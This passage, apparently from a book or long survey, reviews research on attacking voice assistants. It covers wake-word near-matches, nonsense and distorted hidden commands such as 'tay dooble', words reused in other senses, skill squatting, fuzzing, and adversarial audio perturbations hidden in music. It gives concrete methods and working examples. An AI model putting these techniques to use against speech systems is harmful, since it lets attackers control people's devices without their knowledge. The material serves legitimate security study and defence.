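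A generated near-match is useful to an attacker only if people don't notice it. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested near-matches in a synthetic male voice, and the best ones woke Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri every time. But they sounded so much like "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" that a listener might also have mistaken them for the real wake words. A phrase that fits the conversation, such as "fresh parmesan" at dinner, would be far less suspicious.

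The rates from 2020 describe software that manufacturers have since updated or replaced. Thubron notes in *Google agrees to $68 million settlement in voice assistant eavesdropping lawsuit* that Google is moving Android devices from its Assistant to Gemini, its newer AI system. Devices still wake by mistake. In September 2026, *Not All Speech Is Intent* proposed another layer of software to correct false wake-ups, this one acting after the recogniser has produced a transcript.

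### How an Echo sent a private conversation to a contact

A false activation usually only records a few seconds of sound, because the device must also detect a command before it does anything else. In 2018, an Echo near Portland, Oregon, did detect one, and it sent a recording of a couple talking at home to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. The employee called the wife and told her to unplug her Alexa devices immediately, according to Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*.

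According to Amazon's explanation, reported in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, the Echo made four mistakes in a row. It mistook a word in the conversation for "Alexa" and woke up. It then mistook what followed for a request to send a message, and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched something in the conversation to a name in the contact list and asked whether that was right. Finally, it mistook more of the conversation for "right".

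Amazon called this chain of events unlikely. If, for illustration, each of the four mistakes had a one in 100 chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have a chance of one in 100 million. But the later mistakes were probably easier to make than the first. After the Echo asked "To whom?", it only had to match what it heard to a short list of names, and after that to a yes or a no. If the last two mistakes each had a one in five chance, the chance of the whole chain would be one in 250,000. That is still rare for one household, but much more likely to happen somewhere among millions of devices.

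The Echo had also asked two questions out loud, and the couple apparently noticed neither. Spoken confirmation is supposed to catch this kind of mistake, but the device mistook background talk for the answer. This account comes only from Amazon, which had an interest in presenting the event as a freak accident. If the account is accurate, no attacker was involved, but someone who already knew a sound that worked at each step could play those sounds in order instead of relying on chance.

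### The lawsuits over accidental recordings

False activations have also cost manufacturers money. Thubron reports that at the start of 2025 Apple, which denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri recorded private conversations. The settlement received final approval that September, according to The News International's *Google agrees to $68 million settlement over voice assistant spying lawsuit*.

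In a case against Google that began in July 2019, the plaintiffs alleged that devices with Google Assistant had recorded people when nobody had said "Hey Google" or pressed a button, and that Google had passed some of the recordings to outside contractors. They also claimed that sounds such as breaking glass or a smoke alarm could start a recording. On October 13, 2026, a federal judge in California approved a $68 million settlement. National Law Review's *HEY GOOGLE, THAT'LL BE 68 MILLION!* puts the number of claims at about 1.49 million. Buyers of Google devices can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, and people in the group for those recorded by the devices can expect about $2 to $10.

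The second group gets less partly because its case was weaker. The judge had earlier refused to let its members sue as a class, so they would have had to win an appeal before going to trial together. Google denies wrongdoing (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The parties settled before trial, so no court decided how often the devices had woken by mistake or whether the recordings broke the law.

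## Meaningless sounds that are accepted as commands

Most phrases that wake a smart speaker by accident are ordinary words, so anyone in the room could repeat them. An attacker might prefer a sound that listeners could neither repeat nor recognise as a command. Researchers first made such sounds by distorting real commands until they resembled noise. Bispham later replaced the words of a command with made-up words that rhyme with them.

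### Distorting a command until people lose track of it

In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could exploit the differences between human and machine listening. The title is a near-match for "OK Google" that people had already discussed on Reddit, but the experiments used another kind of sound. Recognisers of that period reduced each frame of audio to a short list of numbers, discarding detail that helps people understand speech. The researchers computed these numbers for a recorded command and turned them back into sound. The result was somewhat noisy and lacked much of what a person needed to understand the command, but it kept most of what a recogniser needed.

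The researchers applied this distortion to five commands: "OK Google", two that opened websites, one that made a phone call and one that sent a text message. They played the recordings in a quiet room, through a pair of loudspeakers about 30 centimetres from a Samsung phone running Google Now, Google's assistant at the time. Two of the researchers had listened to around 500 distorted recordings each and picked out 105, which paid online listeners helped them narrow down to the hardest to understand. All the recordings in the final selection worked on the phone. But the researchers had tuned the distortion using Google's own recogniser, so we can't infer from this result how often an arbitrary distortion would work.

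The listeners could replay each clip and earned a small bonus for a correct transcript. More than 95% of them transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the distorted version they wrote phrases like "cookie coo coo", "People hall" and "Seek approval", though one came close with "Open Google". The researchers scored each transcript by the number of phoneme changes needed to turn it into the command, divided by the command's length. The median was 0 for the clear version and 1 for the distorted one, which would mean as many errors as there were phonemes in the command. The exact scale is doubtful because the paper counts "OK Google" as two phonemes when it has eight, but the transcripts leave little doubt that most listeners could not understand the distorted version.

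The longer commands were easier to understand, probably because each word a listener recognized gave a clue to the others. Familiarity also helped, as more people worked out "facebook.com" than "xkcd.com", a much less popular website.

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues tested the same technique in harder conditions and on a newer version of Google's recogniser. They put the loudspeakers about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, and played background noise recorded in places such as a casino and a shopping mall. This was a black-box attack, meaning that the attackers did not know how the target system worked internally and could only submit sounds and observe its output.

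| Command | Machine, clear | Machine, distorted | People, clear | People, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Each machine figure comes from 40 trials, so the apparent improvement on "OK Google" is only two extra successes and means little. The human figures are the share of transcripts that four of the researchers judged to have the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version each person had heard.

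The distorted "OK Google" worked as intended, since phones still recognised it and most people did not. The distorted "Call 911" failed because people could understand it. 94% of their transcripts were right, although the researchers had believed the sound was unintelligible. The researchers suggest that Americans may know the phrase too well to miss it. An attacker who relies on their own ears could make the same mistake, but could avoid it by testing the sound on strangers first, as the researchers recommend.

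Distance and noise also limited the attack. The phones failed to pick up speech from more than 3.5 metres away, or when the command was less than five decibels louder than the background.

### What knowledge of the recogniser adds

Carlini and colleagues then tried a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows how the target works inside. They used CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser with separate acoustic and language models, because the workings of Google's recogniser are secret. They built the sound directly from Sphinx's description of each phoneme, so they no longer needed a recording of a real command. They also made the phonemes much shorter than a person would.

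Producing the sound for "okay google, take a picture" took 32 hours of computation. Sphinx transcribed it correctly 82 times out of 100 when it was played from half a metre away with almost no background noise. Only one of 377 human transcripts of the white-box commands had the right meaning, compared with 230 of 310 for a clear human voice. In another test, the researchers put one of these sounds between two sentences spoken by a person. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it, so most apparently didn't take it for speech.

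Knowing how the recogniser worked therefore let attackers make commands that were almost impossible for people to understand. But the black-box and white-box results don't show that a single attack can be both unintelligible and effective against a commercial assistant. The 82% applies to Sphinx, at close range in a quiet room, and the researchers did not report playing the white-box sounds to Google Now.

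People would also notice both kinds of sound in a quiet kitchen. Vaidya and colleagues argue that people ignore stray electronic noises, and imagine an attacker playing a command through a lift's loudspeaker. That seems reasonable for one short burst in a lift, but less so for repeated bursts at home. Listeners could mistake a sound that resembles speech for a foreign language or a child's game, which is one reason to look at made-up words.

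### Rhymes that mean nothing

Bispham took her idea from primary schools, where teachers use made-up words to check that children can read by sounding out letters and haven't just memorised whole words. For each word of a command, she generated nonsense words that ended in the same sound, and used a computer's word list to remove any real words. The recordings used a clear, undistorted synthetic voice, so a listener could make out the syllables but would find no meaning in them.

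Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) first reported the pilot experiment in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*. They targeted a version of Google Assistant for software developers, which displays its transcripts. The six target commands were "what's my name", "who am I", "turn on light", "turn off light", "turn light red" and "turn light blue". The team submitted nonsense versions of these commands and of the wake phrase "Hey Google" as audio files, testing the wake phrase separately. According to *Nonsense attacks on Google Assistant and missense attacks on Amazon Alexa*, they continued until they had 15 working wake phrases and three working versions of each command.

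The wake phrases took around 200 tests and the commands around 2,000. The Assistant accepted both "shay yooble" and "tay gootle" as "Hey Google". When the synthetic voice said "smots kai spaim", the Assistant transcribed it as "what's my name" and told Bispham her name. Five of the commands reached three successes each, but "who am I" never produced any. For other nonsense, the Assistant either searched the web for any real words it had found or said it didn't understand.

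Nonsense commands sometimes worked even when the transcript was wrong. The Assistant transcribed one as "turn right to Red", which doesn't mention a light, but still turned a light red. The recogniser had made one mistake, and the language-understanding component then made another that produced the action the attacker wanted.

A real attack would have to wake the device and give the command through the air. Bispham combined each of the 15 wake phrases with each of the 15 commands and played all 225 combinations from a phone to a microphone. Four worked, one turning on a light and three turning it red, but they did not work reliably when she replayed them.

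All four successful combinations began with the same wake phrase, "tay dooble". The other 14 wake phrases failed in all 210 of their combinations, although each had worked as an audio file. Playing the sounds through the air may not be the only reason they failed, because Bispham had also switched to a different synthetic voice, the one Amazon uses for Alexa.

She then played 12 of the successful sounds to 20 native English speakers, 19 of whom gave usable answers (17 in the 2018 paper). Three of them recognised one command, "turn on light", and nobody recognised "Hey Google". Eight heard no meaning in any of the clips. Some of the others heard words unrelated to the command, such as "hands off the yacht", and one wrote down what seemed to be French. At least one listener transcribed the sounds as nonsense words, "pern pon clight", which the Assistant never did.

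The people in the experiment were listening carefully because that was their task, so someone cooking dinner would probably recognise even less. But the experiment measured whether people understood the sounds, not whether they would find it strange to hear "tay dooble" from a loudspeaker at home.

### Replacing some of the words or all of them

The main experiment used the same nonsense words but also tested versions with only some of the words changed. The fully nonsensical versions combined parts that had already worked, so their success rates, shown in the last column below, are much higher than the pilot's rate of about 1% and don't apply to nonsense in general.

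| Phrase | Worked with one word replaced | Worked with all words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Hey Google | 52 of 412 | 18 of 75 |
| Who am I | 46 of 65 | 18 of 146 |
| What's my name | 56 of 82 | 57 of 141 |
| Turn on light | 44 of 106 | 65 of 134 |
| Turn off light | 52 of 109 | 83 of 142 |
| Turn light red | 3 of 93 | none tested |
| Turn light blue | 41 of 86 | 63 of 99 |

These results are again for audio files. "Who am I", which had produced nothing in the pilot, now had 18 fully nonsensical versions that worked. The change of synthetic voice and the more selective choice of candidates may both have contributed.

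Bispham found no clear reason for the poor result for "turn light red". A change in scoring may explain part of it. In the pilot, a sound succeeded if it made the Assistant perform the action, but in the main experiment the transcript had to match the command exactly. All three sounds that turned the light red over the air in the pilot had produced slightly different transcripts, such as "turn lights to Red", and would have failed under the new rule. The scoring change can't be the full explanation, because "turn light blue" was scored the same way and did well.

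Over the air, 4 of 35 altered commands worked. The thesis gives 4 of 40, which seems to include the five commands in plain speech. All four kept the real word "Hey" and replaced "Google", as in "Hey wooble", so none was fully nonsensical. None of the 15 that kept "Google" and replaced "Hey" worked, which is surprising, since "Google" is the longer and more distinctive word. With so few tests, the pattern could be an accident of the particular sounds.

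Each set of altered commands was also played to six listeners. For the fully nonsensical versions, 29 of 30 answers reported no meaning. Bispham describes two partly altered versions of "Hey Google, what's my name" as fully effective covert attacks, because they worked over the air and nobody identified the whole command. But four of the six listeners understood part of one version, and three understood part of the other. A person who hears "Hey" and "name" in a strange voice may well notice. In this experiment, the sounds that people found hardest to understand were not the ones that worked over the air.

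### How one misheard word helps with the next

In the main experiment, the Assistant transcribed "grurn thight voo" as "turn light blue" but "skurn thight voo" as "screen side view". These nonsense commands differ only in how they begin, so the transcription of "thight voo" must have depended on more than those sounds.

A language model could produce this effect. It assigns a probability to a whole string of words by multiplying the probability of each word given the words before it:

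P(turn light blue) = P(turn) × P(light | turn) × P(blue | turn light)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "voo" sounds three times as much like "you" as like "blue", but "blue" is 30 times as likely as "you" to follow "turn light". The product is then ten times as large for "blue" as for "you". After "screen side", "blue" loses that advantage, and "view" fits both the sound and the preceding words.

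The Assistant's provisional transcripts are consistent with this. While listening to "grurn thight voo", it displayed "turn", then "current", "turn my", "turn light", "turn light you" and finally "turn light blue". The last step replaced "you", which matches the sound reasonably well, with "blue", which makes a better command.

Later words can also lead a recogniser to accept earlier nonsense as part of a command, because it may revise its transcript until the speaker has finished. The provisional transcripts of "smots kai spaim" included "some months cause pain" and "what's my car's paint" before the Assistant arrived at "what's my name". A human listener heard "smoking cause pain", probably in the same clip. Bispham's lists of successes are consistent with this. Of 40 nonsense substitutes for "turn", 29 worked when "light blue" was left intact, but only 1 of 18 substitutes for "blue" worked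 when "turn light" was left intact. Few words other than "turn" are likely before "light blue", whereas many could follow "turn light".

This evidence doesn't isolate the language model's effect from that of the rest of the system. Bispham had no access to the internals of Google's recogniser, and the first consonants of a phrase can affect how a neural network processes the sounds after them. Separating the two effects would require playing the same sounds to a recogniser with its language model on and then off. Newer recognisers without a separate language model, such as transducers, could still behave this way, because an early mistake can influence their later output.

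### How many versions of one command could work

Bispham's method gave 40 nonsense words that rhyme with "turn", 38 with "on" and 28 with "light", which combine into 42,560 (40 × 38 × 28) nonsensical versions of "turn on light". "Hey Google" has 6,715 such versions, and the six commands together have 165,260.

In the pilot, 15 of about 2,000 nonsense commands worked, or 0.75%. If the same rate applied to all versions of "turn on light", very roughly 320 of them would work. Testing of each command stopped at its third success, which tends to overstate the rate because a lucky run ends the test early. But the 2,000 tests also include those of "who am I", which produced no successes and so lowered the overall rate. If half of the tests were of that command, the rate for the other five would be 1.5%, and the estimate for "turn on light" would double to about 640.

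The main experiment allows a second estimate. When only one word of the command was replaced, 26 substitutes for "turn" worked, 7 for "on" and 11 for "light". These can be combined into 26 × 7 × 11 = 2,002 versions with all three words replaced. When Bispham tested combinations of two such substitutes, 61% worked, and when she added a third to a pair that had worked, 49% did. Multiplying 2,002 by 0.61 and 0.49 gives about 600 working versions. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out versions containing a substitute that fails on its own but works in combination with others.

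The two estimates agree more closely than one would expect, given that the experiments used different voices and different definitions of success. Both suggest that roughly one version in a hundred worked as an audio file, which is several hundred sounds for a single three-word command. Far fewer would have worked when played through the air. The figures describe the Google Assistant of 2018 and 2019, not a current assistant.

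### Six months later

Bispham retested the pilot's sounds after six months. Of the 15 sounds that had worked as wake phrases, 8 no longer did, and the same was true of the 15 that had worked as commands. None of the sounds that had failed as wake phrases now worked, but 40 that had failed as commands did. Of those 40, 24 were versions of "who am I", the only command for which no sound had worked in the pilot.

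| Nonsense versions of | Worked in the pilot | Earlier failures that worked six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Who am I | 0 | 24 |
| What's my name | 3 | 2 |
| Turn on light | 3 | 4 |
| Turn off light | 3 | 7 |
| Turn light red | 3 | 0 |
| Turn light blue | 3 | 3 |

By the second round, the Assistant was harder to wake with these sounds but easier to command. Of the same roughly 2,000 nonsense commands, 15 worked in the first round and at least 47 in the second, of which 7 had also worked in the first round and 40 had not. Excluding "who am I", the number still rose from 15 to 23.

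So much turnover weakens a blocklist, a list of known attacks that a system refuses to accept. If Google had blocked all 15 original commands, the list would have covered only 7 (15%) of the 47 that worked six months later. More than half of its entries would have been sounds that no longer worked.

A blocklist would also have to recognise sounds rather than transcripts, because a successful nonsense command often produces the same text as a genuine one, and blocking "turn on light" would block the owner too. An attacker could get round a list of exact recordings by changing the voice, while a list of approximate sounds would start to reject people who mumble the real command, the same trade-off as with a confidence threshold.

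A manufacturer could instead search for the dangerous sounds itself and repeat the search after each update. At ten seconds a test, all 165,260 versions of the six commands would take 19 days on one machine, or less than a day on 20. That is practical for six commands in one synthetic voice, but an assistant accepts many more commands, from people with different voices, and rhyming is only one way to make nonsense.

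## Meaningful speech that the machine takes for something else

An ordinary sentence attracts less attention than nonsense such as "tay dooble" because listeners think they know what it means. A system can mistake such a sentence for a command by transcribing the words incorrectly, or by transcribing them correctly and matching them to the wrong intent.

Bispham produced both errors with her mock bank on Alexa. When she asked "What is a currant?", Alexa transcribed "currant" as "current" and the bank reported her balance, because one of its sample requests was "What is my current balance?" She got the same response to "What is a three phase current balance protection relay?", a question about electrical equipment. A more accurate recogniser might prevent the first error but not the second, which doesn't require any mishearing because "current" and "balance" are spelled and pronounced the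 same in their banking and electrical senses.

### Reusing the words of a command

Bispham wrote her attack sentences by hand, using two methods. In word substitution, she replaced a word of the command, so "How much money do I have?" became "How much ice-cream do I have?" In word transplant, she put the command's words into a new sentence where they meant something else. "Clear my account", a request to pay a bill, became "She didn't clear off on my account". The mock bank accepted both sentences.

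She then built a larger mock bank with five actions, now including resetting a password and blocking a lost card. She gave the same sample requests to Rasa, an open-source program for language understanding, to compare the two systems. Both had a way to reject irrelevant input. She typed the sentences to rule out transcription errors. In a preliminary check, both systems accepted all five genuine requests and rejected all five harmless remarks, such as "I'll be back in a few minutes".

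| Method | Triggered the intended action on Alexa | Triggered the intended action on Rasa |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Word transplant | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

"Bill of an anchor", which refers to the pointed end of an anchor's arm, triggered a bill payment on Alexa. "Your card is an ace" blocked the bank card on both systems. Alexa also responded to "show me all my mistakes" with the account balance, which was not the intended action. It therefore acted on seven of the ten attack sentences, although it had rejected every harmless remark.

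The word substitution results are weaker than they look, because one of the successful sentences was "tell me the correct balance", which a person would also take as a request for the balance. The word transplant results are stronger evidence, since nobody would expect a remark about an ace to block a bank card.

### Why a short list of actions invites mistakes

A classifier without a fallback has to pick one of its intents, as the mock bank did with "hedgehogs". It commonly gives each intent i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

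P(i | words) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sum covers every intent on the list, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose that "hedgehogs" scores 0.2 for paying a bill, 0.1 for reporting the balance and 0 for listing transactions. These scores are all low, but paying a bill still gets the highest probability, 37%.

If the application had a fourth option, "none of these", with a score of 2, that option would get 69% of the probability and the application would reject the word. But "bill of an anchor" contains "bill", which is common in payment requests. If "bill" raised the phrase's score for paying a bill to 3 and left the other scores unchanged, paying a bill would be the top choice, with 68% of the probability.

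The "none of these" option is likely to fail in this way if it was trained mainly on ordinary irrelevant remarks, which rarely contain banking terms. Rasa's option was trained on a large set of unrelated sentences, and Rasa acted on only three of Bispham's ten attack sentences. That training may have helped, but Rasa and Alexa also used different classifiers, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

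Bispham's mock bank had only 15 to 30 sample requests for each action, and she acknowledges that a commercial application would probably have many more. Her main experiment therefore tested Alexa's own commands, which Amazon had trained on many user requests.

### Testing Alexa's own commands

Bispham used 21 "Easter eggs", joke commands that developers hide in a product, because she couldn't attack a real bank. Saying "open the pod bay door", for example, makes Alexa quote the film *2001*. Ten fluent English speakers wrote sentences that reused the words of these commands in other senses. They had a list of unusual dictionary meanings, such as "tell" for an ancient mound, and could win vouchers for reusing the most words.

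The same person then spoke all the sentences to an Echo Dot from about 60 centimetres away. Bispham discarded any sentence in which Alexa misheard a main word, which left the 147 sentences mentioned earlier. The 15 that worked triggered 12 of the 21 commands. These sentences included "it may force me to be with you", which triggered the command "may the Force be with you", and "open the door, there's a pod in the bay".

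Success depended mostly on word choice. The table divides Bispham's results by whether a sentence used all the main words of the command and no others.

| Sentence | Worked | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used every main word and added none | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Left out or added at least one | 5 | 102 | 5% |

Word order seems to have made no difference, since 60% of the successful sentences and 62% of the failures kept the order of the command. Keeping the grammatical form, such as a question or an instruction, didn't matter either. Alexa seems to have relied heavily on which words were in the sentence and much less on their order and grammar.

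Most of the failures produced an apology or silence, but some triggered a different command. In an informal test before the experiment, Bispham said "buy a coin for a flip", hoping to make Alexa flip a coin. Instead, Alexa added an item to Bispham's Amazon shopping basket. This was more consequential than any of the 15 successes, which only produced jokes and so aren't in the exploitable set.

Bispham reports no listening test for these sentences, although she ran several for her nonsense commands. She relies on the psychologist George Miller's observation that people who hear "He nailed the board across the window" don't notice that "board" has other meanings. That is plausible for a fluent sentence, but "rule the fight - club first!" would sound odd. Other successful sentences were close to the original command, such as "are you more like cats or dogs" for "do you like cats or dogs". The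 number that would have passed as unrelated conversation is therefore unknown, and probably lower than 15.

### Applications with sound-alike names

Bispham's attacks require someone to say or play a sentence within range of the device's microphone. An attacker who publishes a voice application can instead wait for the owner to speak. Users open these applications, which Amazon calls "skills", by name, as in "Alexa, open Sleep Sounds". If Alexa confuses the name of the attacker's skill with that of another, a correctly spoken request for the other skill can open the attacker's. In terms of the exploitable set, the attacker leaves the sound x unchanged and changes M(x), the command that the machine takes from it.

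Until April 2017, Alexa users had to enable a skill before they could use it, according to *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018). Amazon then let them start a skill just by saying its name, which removed a step where they might have noticed it was the wrong one.

The researchers first looked for mistakes that Alexa made consistently. They played it recordings of 188 single words by 60 American speakers and repeated each recording 50 times, because Alexa didn't always transcribe the same recording the same way. It got 68.9% of the words right, and would probably have done better with whole sentences, which provide context. For 24 words, Alexa was wrong more than half the time and more than half of its errors were the same wrong word. For eight of the 24, that wrong word was a homophone of the correct one, as with "sail" and "sale", and for another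 ten it differed by one phoneme.

To test whether an attacker could use these mistakes, the researchers found 27 in recordings of half the speakers and tried them on the other half. For each mistake, they set up two private test skills, one named after the correct word and the other after Alexa's usual error. The wrong skill opened at least once for 25 of the 27 pairs, and more than half the time for 18 of them. The rates varied widely:

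| Name the speaker said | Name of the rival skill | Requests that opened the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Call | 100% |
| Sail | Sale | 95.0% |
| Luck | Lock | 81.9% |
| Full | Four | 26.8% |
| Main | Maine | 3.1% |
| Boil | Boyle | 0% |

Alexa had transcribed "boil" as "Boyle" 94% of the time and had never transcribed it correctly, but it never opened the Boyle skill. The researchers found no clear explanation. A consistent transcription error is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a skill's name is vulnerable.

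Some mistakes affected one group of speakers much more than others. When women asked for "Rip", a skill called "Rap" opened 97.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% overall. When speakers from the Mid-Atlantic states asked for "Fade", "Feed" opened 59.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% overall. An attacker could in principle choose a skill name that mostly affects one group, though the regional figures come from only a few speakers per region.

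Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, studied the same weakness on Alexa and Google Assistant. They illustrate it with a skill called "Capital Won", which could receive requests meant for the bank Capital One. For their experiment, they took 100 random skills from each company's store and had synthetic voices say the names. When an assistant got a name wrong every time, they created a test skill named after the mistake.

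Alexa consistently misrecognised 17 of the 100 names. Of the 17 rival skills, 10 opened with Amazon's synthetic voice and 12 with Google's. Google Assistant made fewer consistent mistakes, and opened 4 of 7 rivals with Amazon's voice and 2 of 4 with Google's. A request for "rent Europe", for example, opened a skill called "read your app".

Another version of the attack works even when the assistant hears every word correctly. Alexa and Google Assistant both looked for the skill name that matched the longest part of a request. A user who said "open Sleep Sounds please" could therefore get a skill called "Sleep Sounds Please" instead of "Sleep Sounds". The researchers tested this by adding "please", "my", "the" or "app" to the names of ten existing skills. Alexa opened the skill with the longer name in 37 of 40 cases. Google Assistant did so only for the ten names with "app", apparently because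 Google filtered out the other added words. But when the researchers changed the spelling of "please" to "plese" and "my" to "mai", Google Assistant opened all 20 skills with those names.

Zhang and colleagues also published four harmless skills on Alexa with names similar to that of a popular skill, "Sleep Sounds". Users of "Sleep Sounds Please" quit immediately after starting it an average of 0.61 times each, compared with 0.06 for a control skill called "Incredible Fast Sleep". Some probably realised from the welcome message that they had opened the wrong skill. More than a fifth of the requests that the sound-alike skills couldn't handle were for sounds that only the original offered. This is better evidence of a practical risk than the laboratory tests, because it comes from ordinary users who didn't know about the experiment.

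A malicious skill could have asked these users for information they would normally give the real one. It could also have said "Goodbye" and then played silence to keep the session open. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would let it keep listening for at least 102 seconds on Alexa and 264 seconds on Google Assistant.

The stores already contained many similar names. Zhang and colleagues found that 4,718 of 19,670 Alexa skills were at risk of this confusion. Most of the similarities need not be malicious. For example, 66 skills were called "cat facts". Kumar and colleagues describe a user of "Phish Geek", a skill about the rock band Phish, who complained that it told him about fish with fangs. The researchers suspected Alexa had opened "Fish Geek" instead, but had no evidence that anyone had planned the mix-up.

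These rates describe the platforms of 2018. The problem still existed when *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) tested a defence against it. The defence admitted 90.83% of the skills that users needed but had a false acceptance rate of 19.83%. Google closed its platform for third-party voice applications in 2023, and Amazon began moving Alexa to a large language model in 2025, so the 2018 success rates can't serve as estimates for current assistants.

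### When the speaker makes the mistake

Users can also misspeak. Someone might say "turn the light in" when they mean "turn the light on", and even a perfect recogniser would transcribe the slip. The intent classifier then has to guess what they meant. *Life after Speech Recognition* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether attackers could exploit those guesses.

The team built LipFuzzer, a program that searches for slips an application is likely to misinterpret. It uses fuzzing, a security technique in which testers feed a program many unusual inputs to find the ones it handles badly. LipFuzzer generates variations on the commands an application expects. According to SUCCESS Lab, the research group that released the tool, these can involve a command's phonemes, word forms, grammar or vocabulary. An attacker could use the results to design an application that exploits a common slip,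 as "Sleep Sounds Please" exploits users' politeness.

The slips that matter vary by language. *Semantic-Fuzzing-Based Empirical Analysis of Voice Assistant Systems of Asian Symbol Languages* describes a similar tool, Harmony-Fuzzer, for assistants that understand Chinese. Its developers thought LipFuzzer's approach was insufficient for Chinese because the languages express meaning differently. They based its rules on speech errors, hesitations and similar expressions in a collection of Chinese texts.

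### Commands heard in another language

To an English speaker, the French words "un petit d'un petit" may sound like "Humpty Dumpty". A speech recogniser could similarly mistake a remark in one language for a command in another. Bispham raised this possibility in 2020, after some of her listeners took nonsense commands for foreign speech, but she didn't test it.

Adding a second language to a recogniser could make this error more or less likely. An English-only recogniser has to fit French speech to English words or reject it, just as it does with nonsense. One that also handles French can transcribe the remark correctly, and the French transcript should usually fit the sound much better than an English command would. But the system also accepts commands in both languages, so a remark could resemble more of them. It also has to identify the language, which is harder when the remark is short.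 Bilingual households could be especially exposed, because a system designed for people who switch languages can't reject a sentence just because the previous one was in French.

### What large language models change

Bispham's word transplants worked largely because Alexa relied so heavily on individual words. A large language model relies more on how words fit together, so it would probably not treat "bill of an anchor" as a request to pay anything. Many sentences of this kind should therefore no longer work as attacks.

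The same ability lets a model act on requests that contain none of the expected words. An intent classifier trained on "turn on the light" would probably ignore "it's dark in here", but a language model might switch on the light. That would help if the speaker wanted light, but it would be a mistake if she was describing a cellar to a friend on the phone. The words have the same literal meaning in both cases, so the model has to work out whether she is asking it to do something.

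An attacker could exploit this uncertainty without hiding a command in a strange sentence. A caller on speakerphone could complain that the house always feels stuffy, hoping the assistant will open a window, and the owner would hear only an ordinary complaint.

Whether language models make fewer of these errors overall depends on which effect is larger. Laskar and colleagues' comparison of recent models can't settle this, because it didn't include an older intent classifier. A direct test would give both kinds of system the same set of actions, then present each with Bispham's 147 sentences and an equal number of remarks like "it's dark in here."

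## Recordings and models altered so that innocent speech carries a command

The attacks described so far require the attacker to find sounds that a speech recogniser already mistakes for commands, such as "tay dooble" or a remark about an anchor. An attacker who can edit a recording can instead take almost any recording, including music, and change it slightly until the recogniser detects a command in it. An attacker who can tamper with the recogniser can make it detect a command in an unaltered recording.

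### The smallest change that produces a chosen phrase

An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to a recording that alters what the machine hears and barely alters what people hear. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treated the search for one as a mathematical problem. Let x be the original recording, d the change, R the recogniser's transcript and t the phrase the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest d such that

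R(x + d) = t

If x is a recording of someone saying "what a lovely evening" and t is the command "unlock the door", a person who plays the altered recording x + d should still hear the remark, while the recogniser transcribes it as the command.

"Smallest" here means quietest. Carlini and Wagner compared the highest peak of the change with the highest peak of the recording, in decibels:

level of d = 20 log₁₀(max|d| / max|x|)

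At −20 dB, the change peaks at a tenth of the height of the recording, and at −40 dB at a hundredth.

A three-second recording contains 48,000 numbers, far too many to adjust by trial and error. But an attacker with a copy of a neural recogniser can calculate how raising or lowering each number would affect the probability of the target phrase, then adjust the recording accordingly. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to train the network, but they adjust the network instead of the recordings.

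Carlini and Wagner attacked the Mozilla recogniser mentioned earlier, a version of the end-to-end system DeepSpeech. They took 100 speech recordings and, for each one, randomly chose ten wrong phrases for the recogniser to transcribe. All 1,000 attempts produced the chosen phrase, with every letter matching. The average change to the recording was −31 dB, or about one thirty-fifth of the recording's amplitude. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Some changes were much louder, at around −15 dB. Each change took about an hour to compute on one graphics processor.

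The attack also worked on five-second clips of classical music, though the change had to be louder, at −20 dB on average. Making DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence was easier than making it write a particular phrase, and required a change of less than −45 dB. The attack could encode up to 50 letters a second, the most that DeepSpeech could output, so a one-second clip could carry a sentence too long for anyone to say in that time.

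These results required complete knowledge of the recogniser, and the altered recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker. Even random noise too faint to disturb ordinary transcription could cancel the quietest changes. Carlini and Wagner made versions that still worked after such noise or MP3 compression, but the changes had to be about 10 or 15 dB louder. They judged how noticeable a change was mainly by its loudness, acknowledged that this may be an imperfect measure, and reported no listening test.

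### Altered music played through the air

A loudspeaker, a room and a microphone all distort sound, and the distortion can destroy the small changes that carry a command. Two teams accounted for this by including a model of the distortion when they calculated the changes, and both hid the commands in music.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, chose songs to carry commands because people play them willingly and share them widely. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser with separate acoustic and language models. They put 12 commands into 26 songs, producing more than 200 altered versions, and Kaldi transcribed every command correctly from the files. They knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so to test the attack over the air they recorded the songs on an iPhone 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker and passed the recordings to Kaldi. With two commands and three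 loudspeakers, the success rate ranged from 60% to 96%. The paper defines success as the share of a command's words that Kaldi got right, so the share of complete commands may have been lower.

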